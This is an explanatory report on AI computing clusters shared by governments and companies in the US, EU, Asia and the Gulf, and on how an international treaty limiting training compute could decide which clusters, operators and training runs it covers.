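# AI computing clusters shared by governments and companies, and how a treaty could cover them

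## Owners, operators and training organizations, and what treaty coverage means

An AI computing cluster is a set of specialized chips networked closely enough to work on one task. Companies and governments use clusters to train AI models, and increasingly they use the same ones. Companies train models on government supercomputers and on clusters that states helped pay for. Cloud companies also run classified regions for governments. These are groups of data centers, cut off from public networks, that handle secret work.

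These arrangements matter beyond accounting and security mainly because researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that would limit AI training. States seldom give up control over their defence and intelligence work, so such a treaty may well exempt government or national security projects. Its drafters would then have to decide which shared clusters the treaty covers. Sorting clusters into "government" and "private" would not help them much, because one cluster can involve five or six different bodies.

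### The layers of a cluster

A cluster needs land and a building with a heavy power supply and cooling. These may belong to someone with no interest in AI, such as a property company or an army that has leased out part of a base. The cluster's owner is whoever holds legal title to the chips inside the building, regardless of who owns the land.

The operator runs the cluster day to day, controls access to it and schedules its work. The tenants are the organizations that rent time on the cluster or receive it as a grant. When a tenant has a model trained there, the training organization is the company, agency or laboratory that decides to train the model and directs the training. The host state is the country where the cluster is located.

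A cluster's owner, operator and training organization can be different parties. Suppose a defence ministry leases land to a property company, which builds a data center there. An investment fund buys 20,000 AI chips and leases them to a cloud company. The cloud company installs and runs the chips, renting 14,000 to an AI developer and 6,000 to the ministry's research agency. The agency wants a model trained on secret documents and hires the developer's engineers to help.

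This cluster is hard to classify as government or private. The government owns the land, and some of the work done there is the government's, but private companies own the building and chips and control the cluster day to day. Even the agency's own model is ambiguous, since the agency decided to train it but the developer's engineers may direct most of the training.

The opposite arrangement is common in the United States. The Department of Energy owns its 17 national laboratories and most of the equipment in them, but at 16 of them a contractor, usually a university, a company or a joint venture, employs the staff and runs the site. At these contractor-operated laboratories, the contractor's employees run supercomputers that the government owns.

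Outsiders can often learn who owns AI chips without learning where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, draws on counts by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalog of data centers, which covers only large sites, shows where about 15% of the chips are. Finding out who is training what is harder still and generally requires records from the operator or the training organization.

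### Ways of sharing

Some operators keep separate machines for different users. A government cluster and a commercial one may share a campus, guards, technicians and an electrical substation but have no network link between them. Under a treaty, these would be two clusters with one operator.

Elsewhere, users divide a single machine. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, reserves some chips for one tenant, and network settings keep that tenant's traffic separate from everyone else's. An operator with strict security needs can also put racks in locked cages and cut cables. If only software separates the tenants, the operator can move the boundary quickly, and a visitor would see identical equipment on both sides.

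Users can also take turns, with the whole cluster serving one for some weeks and then another. Before secret work begins, the operator disconnects outside networks and swaps the storage; afterwards it clears the machine for open use. US security officers call this periods processing. Training suits this arrangement because engineers save a model's parameters at intervals and can resume from the last save, on the same cluster or a different one. A training run can therefore start in one user's period and finish in another's.

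### Why treaty proposals regulate training compute

A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Its size is the total of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a threshold of 10²¹, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Domestic rules have used 10²⁵ or more. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models above 10²⁵ as posing "systemic risk". A 2023 order by President Biden, which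 President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶, and a California bill that the governor vetoed used the same figure.

The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), estimates that a run of 10²² FLOP would take 16 H100s about a week. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a week.

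| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge | under 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | a little over a day |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 11 days |
| 10²⁶ | Biden order; California bill | 16 weeks |

These times are for chips running close to their rated peak. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of that, so they would take two or three times as long.

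The threshold counts operations, although the worry is about what a model can do, partly because capability is hard to measure in advance and more training compute has tended to produce more capable models. Scholefield and colleagues describe the threshold as an initial filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. There is also a practical reason. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical things that a government can count and withhold. Frontier training needs a great many chips, and the amount of compute it takes has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

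Large clusters are also expensive and hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s cost hundreds of millions of dollars new and draw around 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite surveillance reliably finds facilities above that size but may miss smaller ones. Satellites might therefore never detect a building with 5,000 chips, which by the arithmetic above could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in two or three days at peak.

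Compute has other weaknesses as a yardstick. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but that pattern may not continue. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review their thresholds at least once a year. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the compute used in initial training or to include later refinement and use. Developers can also split one training run across several modest clusters in different places, which is called distributed training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centers.

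*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could check compliance with rules on data-center AI within a few years if serious effort went into it.

### What coverage does

A treaty binds the states that join it, and each state then has to impose the treaty's duties on companies and agencies under its jurisdiction. Coverage determines which clusters, organizations or training runs those duties apply to, and therefore who must make declarations, who must let inspectors in, and who is responsible for a breach.

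For example, the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a reporting scheme in which the developer, as the training organization, would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company providing the chips, which is normally the operator, would check that notice before granting access. A treaty would have to cover both companies to keep both parts of this cross-check.

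Inspection falls mostly on whoever controls the building and the logs. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They also describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets outsiders check it. The data center then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

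Some state is ultimately responsible for a breach, but it can be unclear which one when a developer based in one country rents chips in a second from a cloud company based in a third. The UN board warns that developers may rent abroad specifically to escape checks that depend on where the hardware is. A coverage rule has to name the responsible state in such cases, or each of the three can blame the others.

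A carve-out is a clause that excludes something from coverage, most often national security work. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which many states have signed, excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, while each party chooses how to deal with other companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists some of the choices so far. Norway will apply the convention's own obligations to private companies, the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

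Treaties on training need not have a carve-out. The forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out*, which announced the review by Scholefield and colleagues, says the treaty they recommend would ideally apply to public and private developers, for both civilian and military use. Under such a treaty, who holds each layer would affect only who has to file reports and admit inspectors, whereas with a carve-out it can determine whether anyone has to.

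In the invented cluster on ministry land, a carve-out for the research agency's work would make the 6,000 chips it uses an exempt partition, the part of a shared cluster that the treaty no longer covers. Running near peak, those chips perform close to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a week and would pass the EU's figure of 10²⁵ in under three weeks. Inspectors could account for every hour on the other 14,000 chips and still be unable to rule out a large run on the site. A carve-out for government-owned chips alone would exempt none of the 6,000, because the investment fund owns them.

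Drafters also cannot count on civilian and military work being clearly separate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### No such treaty is in force

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits training compute. The Council of Europe convention sets no such limit and has not taken effect. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. By late October it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May (Council of Europe, 2026).

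The year's diplomacy produced communication channels, institutions and appeals. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a line of communication for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how.

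Twenty-nine countries also signed an agreement in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China presents as a body for cooperation and global governance (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission came closer to regulating AI development itself. They called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, but their appeal is not binding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On November 23, Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*).

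### Four possible rules

Drafters who want to limit training, and who expect a carve-out for government work, could tie coverage to any of four things:

- Under an owner rule, a cluster is covered or exempt according to who holds legal title to its chips.
- Under an operator rule, the answer depends on who runs the cluster day to day, controls access to it and schedules its work.
- Under a training-organization rule, coverage follows the company, agency or laboratory that decides on and directs the training, wherever the chips are.
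- Under a cluster-and-run rule, the treaty covers every cluster above a set capacity and every training run above a set number of FLOP, whoever holds them.

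## Government supercomputers and state-funded clusters that companies use

To apply any of the four rules, a treaty body would need to know who owns a cluster's chips, who runs the cluster and who trains AI models on it. It is usually easy to identify who runs the newest American government supercomputers, but often not easy to identify who owns their chips.

### Lux and Discovery

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is one of the US Department of Energy's contractor-operated laboratories. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organization Battelle, runs it. In October 2025 the department and the chipmaker AMD announced a $1 billion partnership to build two supercomputers there, Lux and Discovery. According to an official cited in Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, the department would host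 the computers, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power.

Lux was supposed to be running within six months, but it took about a year. AMD expected the first funded research projects to start on it in October 2026. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on November 20 that it was live. Lux entered that month's Top500 list of supercomputers in 14th place. The ranking understates Lux's importance for AI because the Top500 tests 64-bit arithmetic, while AI developers train models with faster, less precise arithmetic.

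Oak Ridge National Laboratory has published how time on Lux is split. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight AI chips. Half of those hours go to the Genesis Mission, the federal program to speed up science with AI. The other half is for paying public and private partners. AMD will use some of this paid time for its own development and testing and offer some to partners it brings in.

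Lux is shared by dividing hours of use, so no fixed set of chips belongs to either the government or the companies. A paying partner can run jobs on anything from a single node to nearly the whole machine. Partners must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period, and proprietary projects, whose results the customer can keep private, can last up to five years. Oak Ridge advertises Lux as a way to get large numbers of chips without the long reservations that other providers require, and in that respect it competes with commercial clouds.

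The paid half is large enough to matter under most of the proposed treaties. Lux has a little over 4,000 AMD MI355X chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in the same arithmetic, so the whole machine equals roughly 10,000 H100s. In a year, the paid half could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed, or perhaps 5 × 10²⁵ in practice, which is several times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Even the minimum purchase comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak, or perhaps 5 × 10²⁴ in practice.

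It is less clear who owns the chips. The official's account to Reuters suggests that the companies own them, since they supply the machines. But Oak Ridge describes AMD as "co-investing" with the department and says that the laboratory operates Lux on the department's behalf, which would also fit government ownership. Oracle's role is also unclear. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) said that Oracle's cloud infrastructure had a part in Lux, but the laboratory's current description of the machine does not mention Oracle.

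The operator is easier to identify because Oak Ridge runs the machine. But AMD might count as a joint operator, since it helps decide which outside partners get some of the paid time.

The split between Genesis and paid time also doesn't separate civilian from military work. Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the mission's official challenges include speeding up weapons system design. For paid time, Lux's security controls already allow export-controlled software and data. Oak Ridge plans to add stricter controls that would permit work under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on military technology. A defense company could then presumably buy time for unclassified weapons research. A national security exemption could therefore apply to some work in both categories.

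Discovery is due for delivery in 2028 and should start work in 2029. Reuters presents it as part of the same shared partnership as Lux, but Oak Ridge describes Lux as the first example of a new kind of partnership and Discovery as the result of a competitive procurement led by the computer maker HPE. In an ordinary procurement, the department would buy and own the machine. If the companies instead provide the capital and take a share of the computing time, Discovery would be more like Lux. The announcement doesn't give the number of chips or any division of computing time.

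The department's nuclear weapons agency keeps its work more separate. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes plans for two machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Mission and Vision, both built by HPE with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Mission is for classified weapons simulations and Vision is for open research. A treaty could exempt Mission without dividing a single machine into exempt and covered parts, although inspectors might still have to go through the same site security to reach Vision.

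### Solstice and Equinox

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has a similar but much larger partnership. Its *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* set out the original plan, with NVIDIA and Oracle as partners, for a system called Equinox with 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and another called Solstice with 100,000.

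If one Blackwell chip equals about two and a half H100s, Equinox would have about 25,000 H100-equivalents and Solstice about 250,000. Running near its peak, Solstice could pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order, in under five days.

Solstice is now planned to have 100,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, an account of a public talk in May 2026. That would make it considerably more powerful than originally planned. NVIDIA's Ian Buck told the audience that it would be five times as powerful as the entire Top500 list. He was almost certainly comparing low-precision AI arithmetic with the Top500's 64-bit arithmetic, so the figure is of little use for comparing Solstice with other AI clusters.

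Equinox appears to be late. NVIDIA (2025) expected it in the first half of 2026, but it was still being installed at the time of the May talk. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), dated November 24, counts only one Genesis supercomputer as deployed and names Lux as the machine the department had brought online, so Equinox was probably not yet in service. Argonne National Laboratory's undated *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists both systems as "in the planning stages".

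Argonne describes the deal as "shared investments and shared computing power", but does not state the amounts, how computing time will be divided or who owns the chips. UChicago Argonne, a company set up by the University of Chicago, manages the laboratory and would be the natural operator. But Oracle's cloud business is also a partner, and Argonne has not explained who will control access or schedule jobs.

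The machines' stated purpose is science, but that would not keep them below a treaty's threshold. Argonne expects researchers to use them to "develop and train new frontier models" for open science. A laboratory or university would then be doing the training, and the training run could be as large as a commercial one. It has not been disclosed whether NVIDIA or Oracle may also train their own products on the industry share.

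### Government researchers on company machines

Under the Genesis Mission, government-funded researchers also use clusters that companies own. The Argonne deal included immediate access to Oracle's existing AI computers. Microsoft pledged $60 million in support, including $40 million in credit for its Azure cloud and AI services over three years. According to Burt, the mission's consortium had more than 340 members by July 2026, including 157 companies. By late November, the Department of Energy valued the AI tools and computing resources secured from its partners at $2.5 billion.

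That total can't be converted into a number of chips, because it combines computing time with software and other tools. It does mean that an agency project may run on hardware its sponsor has never owned or controlled. When a researcher spends Azure credits, Microsoft normally owns and operates the hardware, and the researcher's institution is the training organization. A rule that exempted chips owned by governments would still cover such a project. An exemption for government training would exclude it, even though it runs in a commercial data center.

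### Private data centers on federal land

The government runs the sites at Oak Ridge and Argonne and shares the machines there with companies, but when a cluster sits on leased federal land, the government may own only the land.

President Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits, which Argonne cited when it announced its deal, also directs agencies to make federal land available to private developers. That month the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia.

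In these arrangements, the developer raises the money, constructs the building and finds the tenants. The law that lets the military lease out land requires a fair return but allows payment in kind as well as in cash. The offers of land do not determine who will own the chips, and the government may learn this only from the eventual lease, if the lease requires disclosure.

A data center on an air base can be as much a private facility as one in an office park, though inspectors would need the base commander's permission to reach it. But if a treaty exempted everything on military land, a commercial developer could escape coverage by leasing land on a base.

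### European AI factories

In the European Union, ownership is easier to trace. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, participating countries and private members, buys supercomputers. Under its founding regulation, it owns the high-end machines it buys, and a national center runs each one. For example, EuroHPC owns JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 NVIDIA chips, and the Jülich research center operates it. The EU paid half of JUPITER's cost, and German public authorities paid the rest.

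The "AI factories," which build on this model, combine supercomputers with technical help for companies. Start-ups and small firms can apply for free computing time. CSC, the Finnish state's computing center, will operate one of the new machines, LUMI-AI, in Kajaani, Finland. Rißka, in *LUMI AI Factory*, puts the contract at €387.8 million and reports that the machine will use AMD's MI430X chips and start in 2027. The supplier is Bull, and Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, reported that this was its first major deal since the French government renationalized it. So two state-owned companies will supply and run the machine for an EU body, largely for the benefit of private firms.

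EuroHPC's regulation gives the EU and the participating countries computing time in proportion to what they paid, and limits paid commercial use to a fifth of the EU's share. Free time for innovation projects is a separate category, and a start-up can use it to train a model it later sells. EuroHPC has generally confined its research calls to civil applications, but the EU began loosening its restrictions on funding dual-use technology in late 2025.

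The planned "gigafactories" would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Private investors are meant to supply most of the capital, so they would probably own most of the chips, and public bodies would receive computing time in return for their contributions. A rule that exempted government property could therefore exempt JUPITER but cover a gigafactory, even if the same start-up trained the same model on both.

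### South Korea and India

South Korea has separated ownership from operation more sharply. In 2025 its government budgeted 1.46 trillion won, about $1 billion, to buy roughly 13,000 NVIDIA chips. It chose three private companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to install the chips in their data centers and run them. Universities, research institutes and companies can apply to use them.

Before those chips were ready, the government rented others from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud for a national competition to build Korean AI models. The start-up Upstage was one of the competitors. A team in such a program can move from rented chips to state-owned ones without changing its staff, model or purpose. If the treaty applied based on who owns the chips, that move could change whether it covers the team's training.

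India took nearly the opposite approach. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies buy and run the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of approved users' costs without needing to own any chips itself. By late 2025 the scheme had listed about 38,000 chips. The largest early award gave Sarvam, a start-up building Indian-language models, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months.

### Gulf campuses for foreign laboratories

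In the Gulf, companies close to the state are building data centers for American AI developers. The best known is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. G42, an Emirati company with state-linked investors, is to build the one-gigawatt cluster on a five-gigawatt campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100s, in 2026. Newer chips would do more computation with the same power.

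The announcement did not specify who would own the chips. G42 might own them and lease them out, or Oracle might install its own in G42's building. US export licenses can also restrict who uses the chips and how.

In November 2025, Elon Musk's xAI and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom. If Humain buys the chips, the Saudi fund will own a cluster on which an American company trains commercial models. An exemption for state-owned chips might cover that cluster, even though the exemption would be meant to protect state secrets.

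### China's state-backed computing centers

China's central government promotes a national network of computing hubs through its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program. Local governments have paid for many AI computing centers, often equipped with Huawei's Ascend chips, and rent time on them to companies at subsidized prices. State-owned telecom companies have also built large clusters. No complete public list shows who owns and runs each center.

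Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute in Shenzhen, has one of the better documented state-funded clusters that companies use. The cluster, Cloud Brain II, has 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, equivalent to only about 1,000 H100s. In 2021 Huawei and its partners trained the language model PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend chips there, and Baidu worked with the laboratory on another large model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

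State-owned companies raise a different difficulty. China Telecom, a state-controlled commercial business that sells phone contracts, owns and runs clusters and has trained large models on domestic chips. Whether an exemption for "government" clusters would include China Telecom's depends on how the treaty defines government. A broad definition could greatly benefit a country with many state-owned companies.

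### How much commercial training has taken place

Much of companies' work on government supercomputers is not AI training. GE Aerospace, for example, has used Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer to simulate the airflow around a new jet engine design. Such work would not count as a training run, but the machine could be large enough for a treaty to cover.

Companies have also trained commercial models on public machines, but the documented cases are modest. When Mistral AI released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, but did not say how much of the training took place there. The Finnish company Silo AI, which AMD later bought, worked with university researchers to train the language model Poro on the LUMI supercomputer. Poro has 34 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual estimate of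 six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The Korean program has supported larger runs. Upstage reported training its Solar Open model on 19.7 trillion tokens, with about 12 billion parameters active at a time, or roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would exceed the threshold that Trager and colleagues proposed, but not the EU's. In India, Sarvam was awarded 4,096 H100s, more than any of these runs required. At a third of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, though Sarvam may not have used all of that compute on one model.

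These cases fall well short of the largest commercial training runs, which have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. In the United States, Oak Ridge lists AMD's development and testing as a use of paid time on Lux, but has not identified any commercial frontier model trained there. The Gulf campuses are the most likely exception, because their builders have intended them for frontier developers from the start. The case for including most of the other arrangements in a treaty rests on what their clusters could do.

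The government computing capacity available to companies is growing quickly, and disclosure is not keeping up. A paying customer on Lux can keep its results private, and neither Oak Ridge nor Argonne has promised to publish the size of each training run. A company could therefore train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP on a shared government machine without outsiders learning of it, unless the company or the operator disclosed it.

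### Who holds what

In this table, "undisclosed" means that the partners' main public announcements do not settle the point.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Owner of the chips | Operator | Who trains there | Chips | Commercial and defense use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (US) | AMD and Energy Department; split undisclosed | Undisclosed | Oak Ridge, under UT-Battelle | Genesis projects, AMD, paying partners | 4,000+ MI355X | Half the hours for paid use; export-controlled work allowed |
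| Discovery (US) | $1 billion partnership with Lux; split undisclosed | Undisclosed | Probably Oak Ridge | Due to start in 2029 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Equinox (US) | "Shared investments"; split undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; Argonne hosts | Probably not yet in service | 10,000 Blackwell | Open science; industry's share undisclosed |
| Solstice (US) | "Shared investments"; split undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; Argonne hosts | Planned | 100,000, now Vera Rubin | Open science; industry's share undisclosed |
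| Leased federal land (US) | Private developers | Developer, tenant or investor | Developer or tenant | Private tenants | Varies by site | Depends on the lease |
| JUPITER (EU) | EU and German authorities | EuroHPC | Jülich research center | Researchers, start-ups, other firms | About 24,000 | Paid commercial use capped; mainly civil |
| EU gigafactories | Mostly private investors | Probably private investors | Private consortia | Planned | About 100,000 each | Public bodies get a share of the time |
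| South Korea's state-bought chips | Government | Government | Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud, Kakao | Companies, universities, institutes | About 13,000 | Commercial models allowed; defense terms unclear |
| IndiaAI Mission | Cloud companies, with state subsidies for users | Cloud companies | Cloud companies | Start-ups, researchers, agencies | About 38,000 | Commercial models allowed; defense terms unclear |
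| Stargate UAE | G42 and partners; split undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI, probably others | Undisclosed; 200 MW in first phase | Commercial; US export licenses apply |
| Cloud Brain II (China) | Government-backed laboratory | Probably the laboratory | Peng Cheng Laboratory | The laboratory, Huawei, Baidu | 4,096 Ascend 910 | Joint work with companies; defense terms unclear |

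## Company-run cloud regions for classified government work

At Oak Ridge, the government and its partners share time on one machine. Classified cloud regions usually have separate machines for secret government work, but a commercial cloud company normally owns and runs them.

### How a classified region works

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened its first classified region in 2014. AWS says its Top Secret cloud offers "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from US citizens with security clearances. The servers have no connection to the internet or to AWS's commercial cloud. Agencies can reach them over dedicated lines from their own networks.

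A region is bigger than a cluster. AWS builds each one from several groups of data centers, spaced apart so that a failure in one doesn't stop the others. A region might contain a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, or mostly ordinary servers for databases and email.

The government has to accredit a cloud region before an agency can put classified data in it. Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level". According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), the top grades are level 5 for sensitive unclassified data, level 6 for classified data and level 7 for top secret or otherwise critical material. Accreditation is designed to protect data, not to measure how much AI training happens in a region.

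The agency pays for what it uses, and AWS advertises this as a way to avoid buying equipment. The company therefore normally keeps title to the chips, but it may not own the site. Amazon reportedly built its first region for the CIA on the intelligence agencies' own premises.

Much of what goes into a classified region comes from the company's ordinary business. The company buys chips from the same suppliers, installs versions of the same software and runs the same AI models as in its commercial regions. The cleared staff are often its own employees. However, the company usually keeps separate machines for classified work. A server that has held classified data is hard to return to commercial use because agencies generally insist on destroying its storage.

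Outsiders have difficulty telling a company's classified cloud business from its commercial one. Amazon still owns the chips in its secret regions, so a count of chips by owner, such as Epoch AI's, can include them without showing that they are used for classified work.

AWS lists private industry among the users of its Top Secret cloud, alongside the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. A defense contractor could presumably train a model there for a government project or for a product it hopes to sell to the government later.

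### Amazon's $50 billion plan

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. The plan covers Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified work, according to heise's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Amazon's announcement did not break down the capacity by type of region, so the classified share could be most of the total or a small part of it.

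The capacity will also be spread over many sites. heise estimates that 1.3 gigawatts is equivalent to 13 to 26 large data centers of 50 to 100 megawatts each. The total would power about 1.3 million H100s, but a single training run could probably use only the chips at one site, or at a few sites with very fast links between them.

One site could still be enough for a large training run. A 50-megawatt data center filled with H100s would hold about 50,000. At peak speed, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under two and a half days and reach 10²⁶ in a little over three weeks. Using part of the site for simulation or ordinary computing would leave fewer chips for training.

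Amazon plans to offer agencies SageMaker, its service for training and customizing models, and Bedrock, its service for running them. The models include Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude and leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hardware will be a mix of NVIDIA chips and Amazon's Trainium chips.

Amazon expected to break ground on the expansion in 2026. Large data centers usually take more than a year to build, so most of the new capacity was probably not running by the end of that year. Before the expansion, Amazon had two Top Secret regions, two Secret regions and two GovCloud regions. Its public descriptions of them don't include the number of AI chips.

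Amazon sells classified regions abroad too. In 2024 Australia agreed to spend at least A$2 billion over a decade on a top secret cloud that a local AWS subsidiary will build and run. Australia is both the host state and the customer, but the parent company is American.

### Microsoft, Google, Oracle and the contracts

Microsoft offers Secret and Top Secret versions of its Azure cloud, and opened the Top Secret one to customers in 2021. In May 2024 it told Bloomberg that it had placed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 there, cut off from the internet. The project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. If Microsoft converted that machine from commercial to classified use, companies can move hardware in that direction even if they seldom move it back.

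Google relies more on Google Distributed Cloud, a self-contained version of its cloud that needs no outside connection. Google announced in 2025 that the US government had authorized the product for Secret and Top Secret work, and that the product could run Google's Gemini models. A customer can have the equipment installed in its own building and choose whether Google, a partner or its own staff will run it. Google could therefore operate the system for one agency but not for another that uses the same product.

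Oracle has isolated regions for intelligence agencies, which gained accreditation for top secret work in 2023.

Two large contracts account for much of this business. In 2020, the CIA awarded its Commercial Cloud Enterprise contract to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. It succeeded a 2013 contract with Amazon alone, worth up to $600 million. In December 2022, the Pentagon awarded its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract to the same companies except IBM. That contract has a combined ceiling of $9 billion and covers every classification level from unclassified to top secret.

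Both contracts let agencies order computing as they need it. The ceiling is therefore a limit on spending, and outsiders can learn little from it about how many chips a company has installed. The intelligence agencies' orders are mostly secret, and the Pentagon's totals combine AI with storage, databases and other cloud services.

### What agencies do with AI inside

Most of the publicly known work consists of running finished models. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the software company Palantir and approved for data up to "secret". AWS supplied the cloud service under Palantir's platform, so this single government deployment involved three companies, with AWS as the operator. Scientific American says that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, although Microsoft had put GPT-4 in its Top Secret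 cloud in May 2024.

These systems typically keep secrets out of the model's parameters. German (2026) explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that the software first searches a library of documents that the user has clearance to read. It then passes the relevant passages to the model along with the question. The model uses them to write an answer, but its parameters stay the same, and many systems erase the exchange when the session ends.

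Agencies have a good reason to let a model search a restricted library instead of training it on their files. If a model learned from all of an agency's files, an analyst cleared only for Iraq might be able to draw out the names of sources in China. Searching the library preserves the need-to-know rule. It also involves no training run, so none of this computing would count under a treaty on training, however many chips the agency used.

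Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on new material, changes the model's parameters. In March 2026 a US defense official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the model would be placed in an accredited data center and trained on the data there. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had allowed training only for older computer vision models and on commercially available data.

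It isn't publicly known whether this training has begun. Even if it has, it may use little compute. Suppose an agency takes a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of secret reports. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s running at peak speed could do in about ten minutes. This would exceed Miotti and Wasil's threshold of 10²¹ FLOP but none of the higher ones.

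Training the original model on a commercial cluster may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty that counted only the compute added by fine-tuning would miss most work of this kind. If it included the original training, the classified fine-tuning would count as the last stage of a very large training run that began as unclassified work.

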